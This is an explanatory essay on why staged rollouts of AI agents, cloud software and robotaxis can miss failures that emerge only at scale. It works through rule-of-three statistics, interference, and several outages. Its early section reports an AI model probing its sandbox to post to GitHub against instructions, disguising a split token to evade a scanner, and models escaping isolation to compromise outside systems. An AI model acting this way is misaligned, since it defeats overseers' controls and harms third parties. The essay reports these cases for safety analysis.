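# Interaction Failures That Staged Rollouts of AI Agents Can Miss

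## Staged rollouts and the safety argument built on them

In a staged rollout, an operator releases a new system to a small share of users, machines or regions, checks the results, and widens access if nothing has gone wrong. Cloud companies release software this way, makers of driverless cars use it to add vehicles and cities, and companies and governments now use it for AI agents. A staged rollout limits the damage a bad release can do and produces evidence about whether the release is bad, but it can do one well and the other poorly.

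An agent system is software that plans and takes actions with tools over many steps. Most today run on a language model, which reads the instructions, decides on the next step and calls tools such as a web browser, a file store, a payment service or sometimes another agent. There is no agreed definition, but this one is close to the common features listed in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents.

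The small first stage of a rollout is called a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Engineers run the new version on a small part of the service and the old version on the rest, then compare the two. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty release that makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. Installing it everywhere would make 20% of all requests fail, while sending it only 5% of the traffic would make 1% fail and let the operator withdraw it before most users notice. That 5% is the exposure share, p, the fraction of the whole population that runs the new system at a given stage.

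Google's calculation assumes that damage grows in proportion to the traffic exposed. That is reasonable for many defects, such as a broken button, which fails for each user separately. It would not hold for an agent that rebooks passengers when an airline cancels a flight. An engineer would find nothing wrong with any single copy, and a hundred copies would also work well. But if a storm closed an airport and fifty thousand copies tried to book the same few hundred seats, each retrying every second, the booking site would go down for everybody, including people who have never used an agent.

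This is an interaction-driven failure, a harm that depends on how agents affect each other, shared resources or outside parties, and that testing one agent alone would not reveal. A counterparty is a person, firm or agent that the deployed agent deals with but the deployer does not control. The airline in the example is a counterparty, and so is a fraudster who lists seats that do not exist. Counterparties have their own aims, and some will study an agent only once there are enough copies to make the effort worthwhile.

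### The gradual-exposure argument

Behind most staged rollouts lies an inference. The system was safe at small exposure, so it will probably be safe at larger exposure. This is the gradual-exposure argument, and it rests on four premises:

1. The early users, and the work they give the system, resemble the later ones.
2. The harm per agent does not change as the exposure share grows.
3. Failures show before the operator moves to the next stage.
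4. The operator can reverse the release, and reversing it stops the harm.

If one of these is false, a clean stage is weaker evidence or no evidence at all, though it may still have limited the damage.

OpenAI has built much of its safety policy on a form of this argument, which it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts it with an older view at the company. When OpenAI's staff expected advanced AI to arrive in one jump, they treated each existing system with more caution than its power warranted, and at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. They now expect a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, people learn how to make the next system safe by watching the current one in use, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Real use reveals threats that theory would miss, and gradual release gives society time to adapt. OpenAI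 cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems", and says that riskier models may have to stay in constrained environments or with trusted users.

The best evidence for the policy comes from a 2026 episode at OpenAI. In May, the company announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, reports that during this use the model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user.

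In one case, staff set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to keep it off the outside network. It found one and posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them when it needed the token, so the scanner never scanned the whole string.

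OpenAI's existing evaluations had caught none of this. Staff paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. They trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When they replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

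This is a strong defence of starting small. If OpenAI had gone straight from its evaluations to a general release, the same behaviour would have appeared among millions of users. But each failure in the account required only one model, one task and a lot of time. The evaluations missed these failures because the tests were too short, and a longer run by a handful of employees was enough to reveal them. The exposure share did not affect whether they appeared. The episode therefore supports the premise that failures show early, but only for failures that a single agent can produce alone. Because none of these failures depended on the number of agents, the episode leaves open whether harm per agent stays constant as that number grows.

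The same account includes a case that weakens the premise that a rollout can be reversed. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which another firm was evaluating on the same contest. The idea that spread was a good one about learning rates, so it did no harm. Flawed code or a leaked password could have spread the same way, and switching off the model would not have undone that. A model in an internal stage can also affect outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges.

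Governments recommend staged rollouts too. Singapore launched its framework for agents at Davos in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from the ministry MDDI, presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. In version 1.5, released on 20 May, IMDA advises organisations to consider rolling agents out gradually, starting with trained or experienced users, a short list of approved tools, or lower-risk internal systems.

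GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, did all three. In October 2025 it gave two AI coding assistants to its own employees only. It barred employees from connecting the assistants to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to other software, and kept the assistants away from critical infrastructure. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and tested a controlled way to reach approved tools. The next phase brings in developers at other agencies, and then vendors and contractors.

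These restrictions contain risk carefully, but they weaken the early stage as evidence because each one makes it less like the later stages. From a quiet first phase, GovTech can learn a good deal about its own trained staff using assistants without outside tools, but little about contractors using assistants with them. GovTech doesn't claim otherwise, and the lessons it reports are practical, such as network settings and the burden on people who approve the agents' actions. The same tension arises when a government helps choose the early users. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reported that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, with US officials approving access "customer by customer". Choosing customers for their trustworthiness is reasonable, but it produces a group very unlike a random sample of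 later users.

In version 1.5, IMDA added a warning that when many agents work together, behaviour can emerge that "cannot be predicted from testing each agent individually", and that some failures may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. It recommends continued monitoring after deployment. This is sound advice, but monitoring can only catch an interaction if the rollout stage is large enough for the interaction to happen.

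### What a clean record is worth

How much should an operator conclude from a stage in which nothing went wrong? Statisticians have a short answer, the rule of three. Suppose an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, and let q be its unknown failure rate. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. Now find the value of q at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

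For small q, ln(1 − q) is nearly equal to −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, that upper bound is about one in 1,000, though the true rate may be far lower. The bound holds only for the conditions in which the tasks took place.

Under this bound, a small number of clean trials proves very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the bound's exact form to when an agent may act without a person approving each step, and disputes a rule of thumb that asks for ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of about 26%. Lowering the upper bound to 0.5% takes 598 clean trials. Even then, an agent that did fail 0.5% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

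When a system must hardly ever fail, showing that it is safe enough can take an impractical amount of testing. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its maker would need about 275 million miles without a death. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites this figure from earlier work. If the maker already had strong grounds for thinking the car much safer than that, the distance would fall to 69 million miles, which is still impractical to drive before selling the car.

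Gradual exposure offers a way around this, because nobody has to prove on the first day that the system will be safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses aircraft as an example. A successful type may fly 100 million times or more, but flight tests before certification might supply only about 1,000 flights. The regulator can require just enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. Six months without a failure then support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

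Bishop and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically. In one of their examples, a decision maker is initially 80% confident that a driverless car's accident rate is no worse than about the human average, and wants 90% confidence that the coming period will pass without a mishap. Under their cautious assumptions, each stretch of safe driving justifies about three times as much further driving. For example, one car drives for a month, three cars drive for the next month, and nine drive for the month after that. Together they have driven 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months for nine cars. This multiplication works only in the early period, and a single mishap eliminates the confidence completely.

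This is the most careful form of the gradual-exposure argument, and its developers state openly what it requires. The probability of failure on each trip must stay the same over time. Future trips must also have the same mix of conditions as past ones, which is hard to arrange early on because one test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will eventually drive. Bishop and colleagues think these requirements can be met by, say, a self-driving truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they concede that the surroundings will change, if only "due to the increasing presence of AVs" (autonomous vehicles). They suggest that this may well make the roads more benign. They may be right, but that is a guess about whether harm per vehicle rises or falls as p grows, and if it is wrong, the calculation will underestimate the risk.

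Evidence also loses value when the setting changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates this loss for driverless cars. In its worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting was easier, with adverse scenarios making up 9% of the total rather than 14%. The ratio of about eight to one depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason to avoid the habit of simply adding old and new trials together.

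A further difficulty is that ten thousand copies of one agent, all doing similar office work in the same week, are not ten thousand independent trials in any strong sense. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how doubts about independence affect an assessor's confidence, again with driverless cars as an example. If the assessor suspects that the trials are correlated, a lengthening run of clean results eventually starts to lower confidence, because an operator would also see a very long clean run if each trial more or less repeated the one before.

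Some safety engineers would abandon this reasoning altogether. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk about driverless vehicles, argues that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased deployment of software updates has the same problem. It proposes that deployment grow with the safety case instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. The proposal has merit for interaction-driven failures because whoever writes a safety case has to explain why a hundred thousand agents should be as harmless together as a thousand were, whereas an operator with a clean record can go on to the next stage without considering the question.

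### Interference

Experimenters use the term "interference" when one unit's outcome depends on which other units received the treatment. A trial of a headache pill normally has no interference, because one person's pill doesn't affect another person's headache, but a vaccine trial has plenty, because vaccinated people are less likely to infect others. Trials of agents that share servers, markets or messages are more like vaccine trials.

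Counting pairs of agents gives a first idea of how much a small stage can leave out. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, each with one agent. A 1% stage has 10,000 agents, which form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. Full release will have about 500 billion pairs, so the 1% stage contains about 1/10,000 of them. In general, a stage with a fraction p of the agents contains only about p² of the pairs and about p³ of the groups of three.

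Combined with the rule of three, this means that the same stage without failures supports two very different forecasts. If failures belong to single agents, seeing none among 10,000 agents puts the rate below 3 in 10,000, so full release should bring at most about 300 failures. But if failures belong to pairs, seeing none among 50 million pairs is compatible with about 30,000 failures at full release. Even that limit is optimistic, because pairs that share an agent are not independent trials. Most pairs of agents will never meet, but if meetings happen at random, the stage still covers the same share of the pairs that do. It covers a larger share when agents deal mainly with a fixed circle, such as the colleagues in one office, and the operator releases to the whole office at once.

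As a second example, suppose the number of harmful events per 10,000 tasks is 1 + 50p, where p is the fraction of the full release. The 1 comes from agents acting alone, and the 50p comes from agents affecting one another through a shared resource. The operator measures 1.5 at the 1% stage, but the rate rises to 51 at full release. An operator who assumes the early rate will hold underestimates the final rate by a factor of 34. Nothing in the early measurement looks alarming, and it would take a couple of hundred thousand tasks to tell 1.5 apart from 1 with any confidence.

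A canary release always has a comparison group, but using it here makes the interaction harder to detect, because the comparison subtracts any harm the two groups share. Suppose the old version does no harm of its own, but its users depend on the same shared resource, so the spillover of 50p affects them as well. At the 1% stage, the new version shows 1.5 harmful events per 10,000 tasks and the old version shows 0.5, a difference of 1. At a 50% stage, the figures are 26 and 25, and the difference is still 1.

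Google briefly warns its engineers that a bad canary could also harm the control group. The same chapter advises them to choose measurements that outside factors do not influence, which is right for ordinary defects. But when the new version interferes with the old one, an engineer who sees the old version getting worse may well blame the network and exclude the decline from the evaluation. To recover the missing 50, the operator has to look at how well each version performs as well as the difference between them, for instance by exposing different shares of separate markets to the new version and checking whether both versions do worse where the share is higher.

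## Cloud outages that canary releases did not prevent

Cloud companies have long experience of staged releases, and they publish detailed accounts of the outages that happened anyway. Google reports that most of its incidents start when someone releases new code or settings, so trying each change on a little live traffic first, known as a canary release, should prevent many of them. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley cite an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice, which leaves three quarters unprevented.

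### A canary release, step by step

The engineer first chooses the machines for the canary group. The group must be small enough that its failure would do little harm, yet large and varied enough to resemble the rest of the service. Any big fleet contains unusual machines, such as a server on a congested stretch of network, and a single one can skew the results of a tiny canary. Google also advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's results.

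Google recommends judging a canary by at most a dozen metrics, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. For a web service, its first choices are the share of requests that return an error and the time each response takes. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users, and after enough false alarms, staff start to ignore the canary or turn it off.

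Teams must compromise on how long to watch a canary. A team that releases every day cannot watch each one for a week, but a handful of requests reveals little about a service that handles many kinds. The time of day also matters, because performance defects usually appear only under heavy load and a canary that runs overnight will probably miss them. A failed request shows up immediately, but queue length may need a longer wait or a larger canary to give a clear signal. Much of the trouble in the outages below built up in queues.

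The engineer then compares the two groups over the same period. Comparing the whole service before and after the release would confuse the effect of the release with the difference between, for example, a Sunday and a Monday. The measuring window must also fit within the canary period. If the canary lasts 30 minutes and the error count covers the past hour, the engineer will wrongly attribute earlier faults to the canary. Google also advises checking the service against a fixed target to catch harm that the two groups share.

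The last step is to decide whether the release should continue. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central Google service that automates the analysis. Depending on the result, the change proceeds, is rolled back, or waits for human review. A release that passes moves to a larger group, where subtler measurements become worth making.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a configuration update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was defective and sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported. CrowdStrike had not staged the update's release.

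A canary would have easily caught the CrowdStrike failure, because each machine crashed independently of the others when it loaded the file, then restarted. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in ten thousand of the affected machines, it would have lost about 800 of them, seen them drop off the network within minutes, and stopped the release.

Recovery was slow because machines that crashed during startup had trouble downloading the fix. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online as of 29 July, ten days later. So the fourth premise of the gradual-exposure argument, that the operator can reverse the release, also failed. If the release had reached only 800 machines, the slow recovery would have disrupted only a few customers.

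### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google had a worldwide outage even though it had staged the release. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a page on an outage-tracking site, reproduces Google's full report. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. Each region runs Service Control with its own policy database, but Google copies any change in that data to all regions almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide.

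On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the fault did not appear in any region. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region and crashed again each time it restarted and read them.

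Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compared the rollout to laying land mines across the regions. The faulty code never ran in those two weeks, however many requests Service Control handled, so the rule of three gives no upper bound on the code's failure rate.

Google believes that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually by project and region, would have caught the problem in staging. That is probably right if someone had made the risky kind of policy change while the code was only partly enabled. If engineers had enabled it everywhere during two weeks without such a change, the outcome would have been the same. Google will also spread policy data in steps, with enough time between them to detect problems, which addresses the cause more directly. Operators of AI agents likewise need to stage more than code, because new instructions or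 a new list of tools can change an agent's behaviour as much as new code can.

This first failure was much like CrowdStrike's. One bad policy would have crashed even a single server, so staging the data would have exposed the fault. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 they had finished rolling out an off switch they had already built for the new check. The smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, including us-central1 in Iowa, a different kind of failure followed when the restarting copies of Service Control all went to the same database at once and overloaded it.

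The usual protection is randomised exponential backoff. Each program waits a random time before trying again, and waits longer after every failure, so the retries spread out. Service Control did not have it. Engineers had to hold back restarts and send traffic to other databases, and full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

This half of the outage depended on the size of the region. Without backoff, the program restarted cleanly in small regions but overwhelmed its database in large ones. A cautious rollout might well begin with the small regions, where even deliberately crashing the program would not have revealed the restart problem.

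### AWS, October 2025

Four months later Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage that also came in two parts. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, in the Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. An automated process called the Planner writes plans for which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of another process, the Enactor, apply those plans independently, so that the system survives if one of them fails. Late on 19 October, this happened:

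1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started applying it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest.
3. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one.
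5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then the one in use.

That left DynamoDB's regional address empty and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to repair them by hand. A single Enactor could not have caused this failure, and several running together would cause it only with very unlucky timing. A canary of a new Enactor could therefore have run beside the others for months without triggering it.

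Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon because work had piled up. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server, and manager processes confirm these leases every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight. When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to re-establish them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue, which led to what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

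Invented figures illustrate the effect of size. Suppose a manager can restore 100 leases a minute, and an attempt expires after 10 minutes. The manager can restore 500 lapsed leases in 5 minutes, but if 5,000 lapse, most of the attempts expire while they wait and go back into the queue. A trial with 500 servers would recover every time.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which emptied their queues, and by 5:28 all the leases were back. The system that sends network settings to new virtual machines then built up a backlog and did not return to normal until 10:36. Meanwhile, the health checks for load balancers, which share out traffic among machines, brought in new machines whose network settings had not arrived. The checks marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service,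 restored it, then removed it again. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal.

AWS is now adding tests of lease recovery to its existing scale tests. This is a better response than a more careful canary because the failure occurs only when many leases have lapsed, and engineers can create that condition on purpose.

### Overload that outlives its cause

The lease collapse is an example of a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) developed a general framework for such failures in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, based on examples they had seen over years of running large systems. They call these failures black swans because nothing in a system's past suggests they will happen. In their framework, a stable service has a low enough load to recover from a temporary overload. A vulnerable service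 also works normally, but it runs closer to its limit, and a temporary overload can cause a collapse that it doesn't recover from on its own.

Retries are the simplest way this can happen. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and users' programs try each request up to three times. A brief fault makes every request fail.

- At a normal load of 300 requests a second, the total rises to 300 × 3 = 900. The server can handle that, so it clears the backlog, the answers arrive on time again and the retries stop.
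- At a normal load of 700, the total rises to 2,100. The queue grows until users' programs give up on each request before the answer comes, and send it again. The original fault has gone, but the retries alone now keep the server overloaded, and it stays down.

The threshold is 1,000/3, or about 333 requests a second. At loads between that and 1,000, the service looks healthy on any ordinary day. Charapko (2024) uses similar figures in a talk to engineers, and classifies a service with a capacity of 1,000 and a normal load of 750 as vulnerable.

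Even during the collapse, the server has enough capacity to meet users' needs. They need 700 answers a second and it can produce 1,000, but the answers come too late to be useful. Engineers use the term load shedding for rejecting excess requests immediately. If the server did this, and each rejection took little work, its remaining answers would arrive in time and the service would recover.

Now add a canary. The load stays at 700 throughout. The old version sends each request once and gives up, while the new version sends it up to three times. If a share p of the traffic comes from the new version, a fault produces

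700(1 − p) + 2,100p = 700(1 + 2p) requests a second.

At a 5% stage that is 770, and at 20% it is 980, so the service recovers both times. At 25% it is 1,050, and the service stays down. The threshold is p = 3/14, or about 21%. An operator would learn this only if a fault occurred during a stage above the threshold. Otherwise, the new version would probably look slightly better than the old one, because its retries recover the occasional lost request, and it would pass every comparison up to full release.

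*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. It attributes at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty settings or undetected bugs. In more than 55% of cases, engineers recovered by shedding load directly. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days.

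The count is uncertain because public reports are often vague, and the researchers mark several of their cases as only plausible. Companies also tend to publish reports on severe outages, so nobody can use them to estimate how often metastable failures occur. But 4 out of 15 is a large share of one company's worst outages, and a small canary is poorly placed to detect this kind of failure.

Operators often choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache, a store of ready answers that handles 90% of requests, the database can support 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

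Heavy retries don't always lead to a metastable failure. In August 2026, optical fibre maintenance reduced network capacity in Google's Oregon region, and automatic rerouting failed. Google Cloud (2026) reported cascading retries and more than two hours of disruption across many services, but the services recovered once capacity was restored.

Whether a service recovers also depends on the size and length of the shock. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that handles 35 requests per time step, with clients that normally send 30 and retry every four steps. After one surge in demand, the system returned to normal. After a worse one, the backlog kept growing without limit even though demand had fallen back to 30. A service could therefore recover from a real fault during a rollout stage but not from a slightly worse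 one later.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to components that are stable alone but destabilize one another. In the simulation, the client retried requests to get an answer, and the server worked through everything in its queue, including retries of requests it had already served. Exponential backoff fixed the problem, as did having the server handle original requests before retries, which avoided the delay that backoff adds. Engineers can look for such loops in a design before any outage occurs. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing models with simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. The predictions depend on how accurate the models are, but they can cover loads that a canary never reaches.

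### When agents run the service

AI agents can strain cloud services as customers, for instance by flooding a shared job queue, but they are also starting to take over the work of the engineers who run those services. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first to every alarm and call a human only when they can't solve the problem. Tane has started a company based on this idea. Hochstein expects it to work in many cases, but he worries about an outage in which an agent tries a fix, makes things worse and tries again. Humans would then arrive late and have to untangle the agent's actions as well as the original fault. He can even imagine them fighting agents that keep intervening.

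This is a forecast, but simpler automation has already done something similar. The AWS health checks kept removing working equipment until engineers switched the removal off. An agent could be harder to predict. The retry program in the example stops after three attempts, whereas an agent that fails three times might restart the server, move the work elsewhere or find another route, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it met restrictions. Engineers could then no longer assume a fixed multiplier of three when calculating a safe load.

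Agents working for different customers could also make the same sensible decision at the same time. In October 2026, a data centre serving one zone of Google's London region lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reported that automatic systems, including customers' own, redirected work to the neighbouring zones, and that the sudden influx filled them and caused errors across the region. Moving to a neighbouring zone is the right choice for any one customer, and a firm that tested its agent on a simulated power cut would find room there every time, because no other customers would be moving.

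The agents that respond to outages may also fail together. In February 2026, Google Cloud made a faulty change to a safety filter that all its Gemini models share. Errors rose across those models for nearly two hours, and the problem also affected Google's own AI support agent. Operations agents built on the same models could have become unreliable at many companies at once. Human engineers don't depend on a safety filter, though a surge of calls for help can overwhelm them too.

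Giving the agent a small share of the work first would reveal little about how it handles major outages, because they are rare. At the AWS rate of fifteen in a decade, or 1.5 a year, a three-month trial has about a 69% chance of containing none if outages come at random. The agent would spend such a trial on problems like full disks and expired certificates, which it might handle very well. Observing five major outages would take more than three years on average. Even if the agent handled all five successfully, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 45% of major outages. They could get more cases by deliberately breaking a test system, provided it is large enough for the queues to form.

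## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar overload in San Francisco, but the requests were queuing for people instead of servers. Waymo, now owned by Alphabet, began as Google's self-driving project in 2009 and expanded slowly for most of its history. California also issues permits in stages. A company must first get permission to test, then attest to 30 days of driving in the state before its cars can carry passengers.

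Regulators approved Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023 (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Waymo was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, double the number a few months earlier (Mathews, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*, 2024). By early December 2025, it had completed 14 million trips that year, more than triple the 2024 total (Curry, *Waymo Accelerates*, 2025). It had over 2,500 cars.

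### What happened on 20 December

On Saturday 20 December, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city's electricity customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When its software is uncertain, a car can send remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits at the junction until somebody answers.

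Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for about the first five hours. At around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot. Rides resumed about a day later, on Sunday evening, according to Nusca's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

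That Saturday the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). That is roughly eight for each of the 829 cars. An engineer who tested one car at a dark junction would have approved it, and an engineer who watched the whole fleet until late afternoon would have approved the fleet.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, but that must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

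SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes, so the hotline had a queue too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who deal with each car separately would struggle to clear that kind of jam, because one car may have to move before another can.

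### A shared event and a small team

The power cut put hundreds of cars in front of dark signals on the same evening, and Waymo's support team had too little capacity for the surge. With enough staff ready to answer, each car would have been delayed by only a few seconds. Waymo has not published its staffing, but its account supports the inference that it had sized the team for ordinary demand. Waymo says that staff usually answer promptly, that the confirmation rule dates from early deployment, and that it is now revising the rule "to match our current scale". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, which may have added to the delays, though Waymo attributes them to the backlog.

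Waymo also says the same practice had worked in smaller outages. Invented figures show why it would. Suppose a remote assistant takes 30 seconds per request and can therefore answer 120 an hour. Suppose also that each car sends one request every five hours on an ordinary day and two an hour in a power cut.

| | Fleet of 50 | Fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants on duty | 2 | 4 |
| Requests they can answer per hour | 240 | 480 |
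| Requests per hour on an ordinary day | 10 | 200 |
| Requests per hour in a power cut | 100 | 2,000 |

In the small fleet, the two assistants are busy less than half the time even during the power cut, and a car typically waits a few seconds. In the large fleet, if the power cut covers the whole service area, requests arrive four times as fast as the team can answer them, and after ten minutes more than 200 cars are standing still.

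A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue eventually levels off. By then only 240 cars are still driving, and at two requests an hour each, they send the 480 an hour that the team can handle. The other 760 are stuck at junctions, each for about an hour and a half. The queue clears once the lights come back, so this is not a metastable failure, but the roads need to be clear before then.

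The operator of the large fleet has not been obviously careless. It doubled the team, whose staff are idle more than half the time on an ordinary day, and it had a good reason not to hire twenty times as many people. When cars run into difficulty independently, a large fleet's demand for help is steadier relative to its size. If requests average ten an hour, the number typically varies by about three either way, or 30%. If they average 200, it varies by about 14, or 7%. A large fleet can therefore manage with less spare capacity per car, unless something makes all the cars need help at once.

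In this example, the team falls behind when there are more than 60 cars per assistant. The small fleet has 25 cars per assistant and the large one has 250. Outsiders cannot make this calculation for Waymo's real fleet. At the March hearing, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, SFCTA reports, and its representative had no figure for the extra staff it had hired to handle surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

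### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the context to cross dark signals with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert, so that staff can step in sooner. Waymo has given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

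Reducing requests is probably the right fix for dark traffic signals. In the example, four assistants would be enough if each car sent a little over three-quarters fewer requests, whereas answering every request would take at least 17. But the fix is specific to power cuts. After an earthquake, the cars would send the same team requests about other problems, such as rubble or a closed bridge. For that reason, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars again blocked San Francisco traffic for hours, and some had to be towed with dead batteries, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

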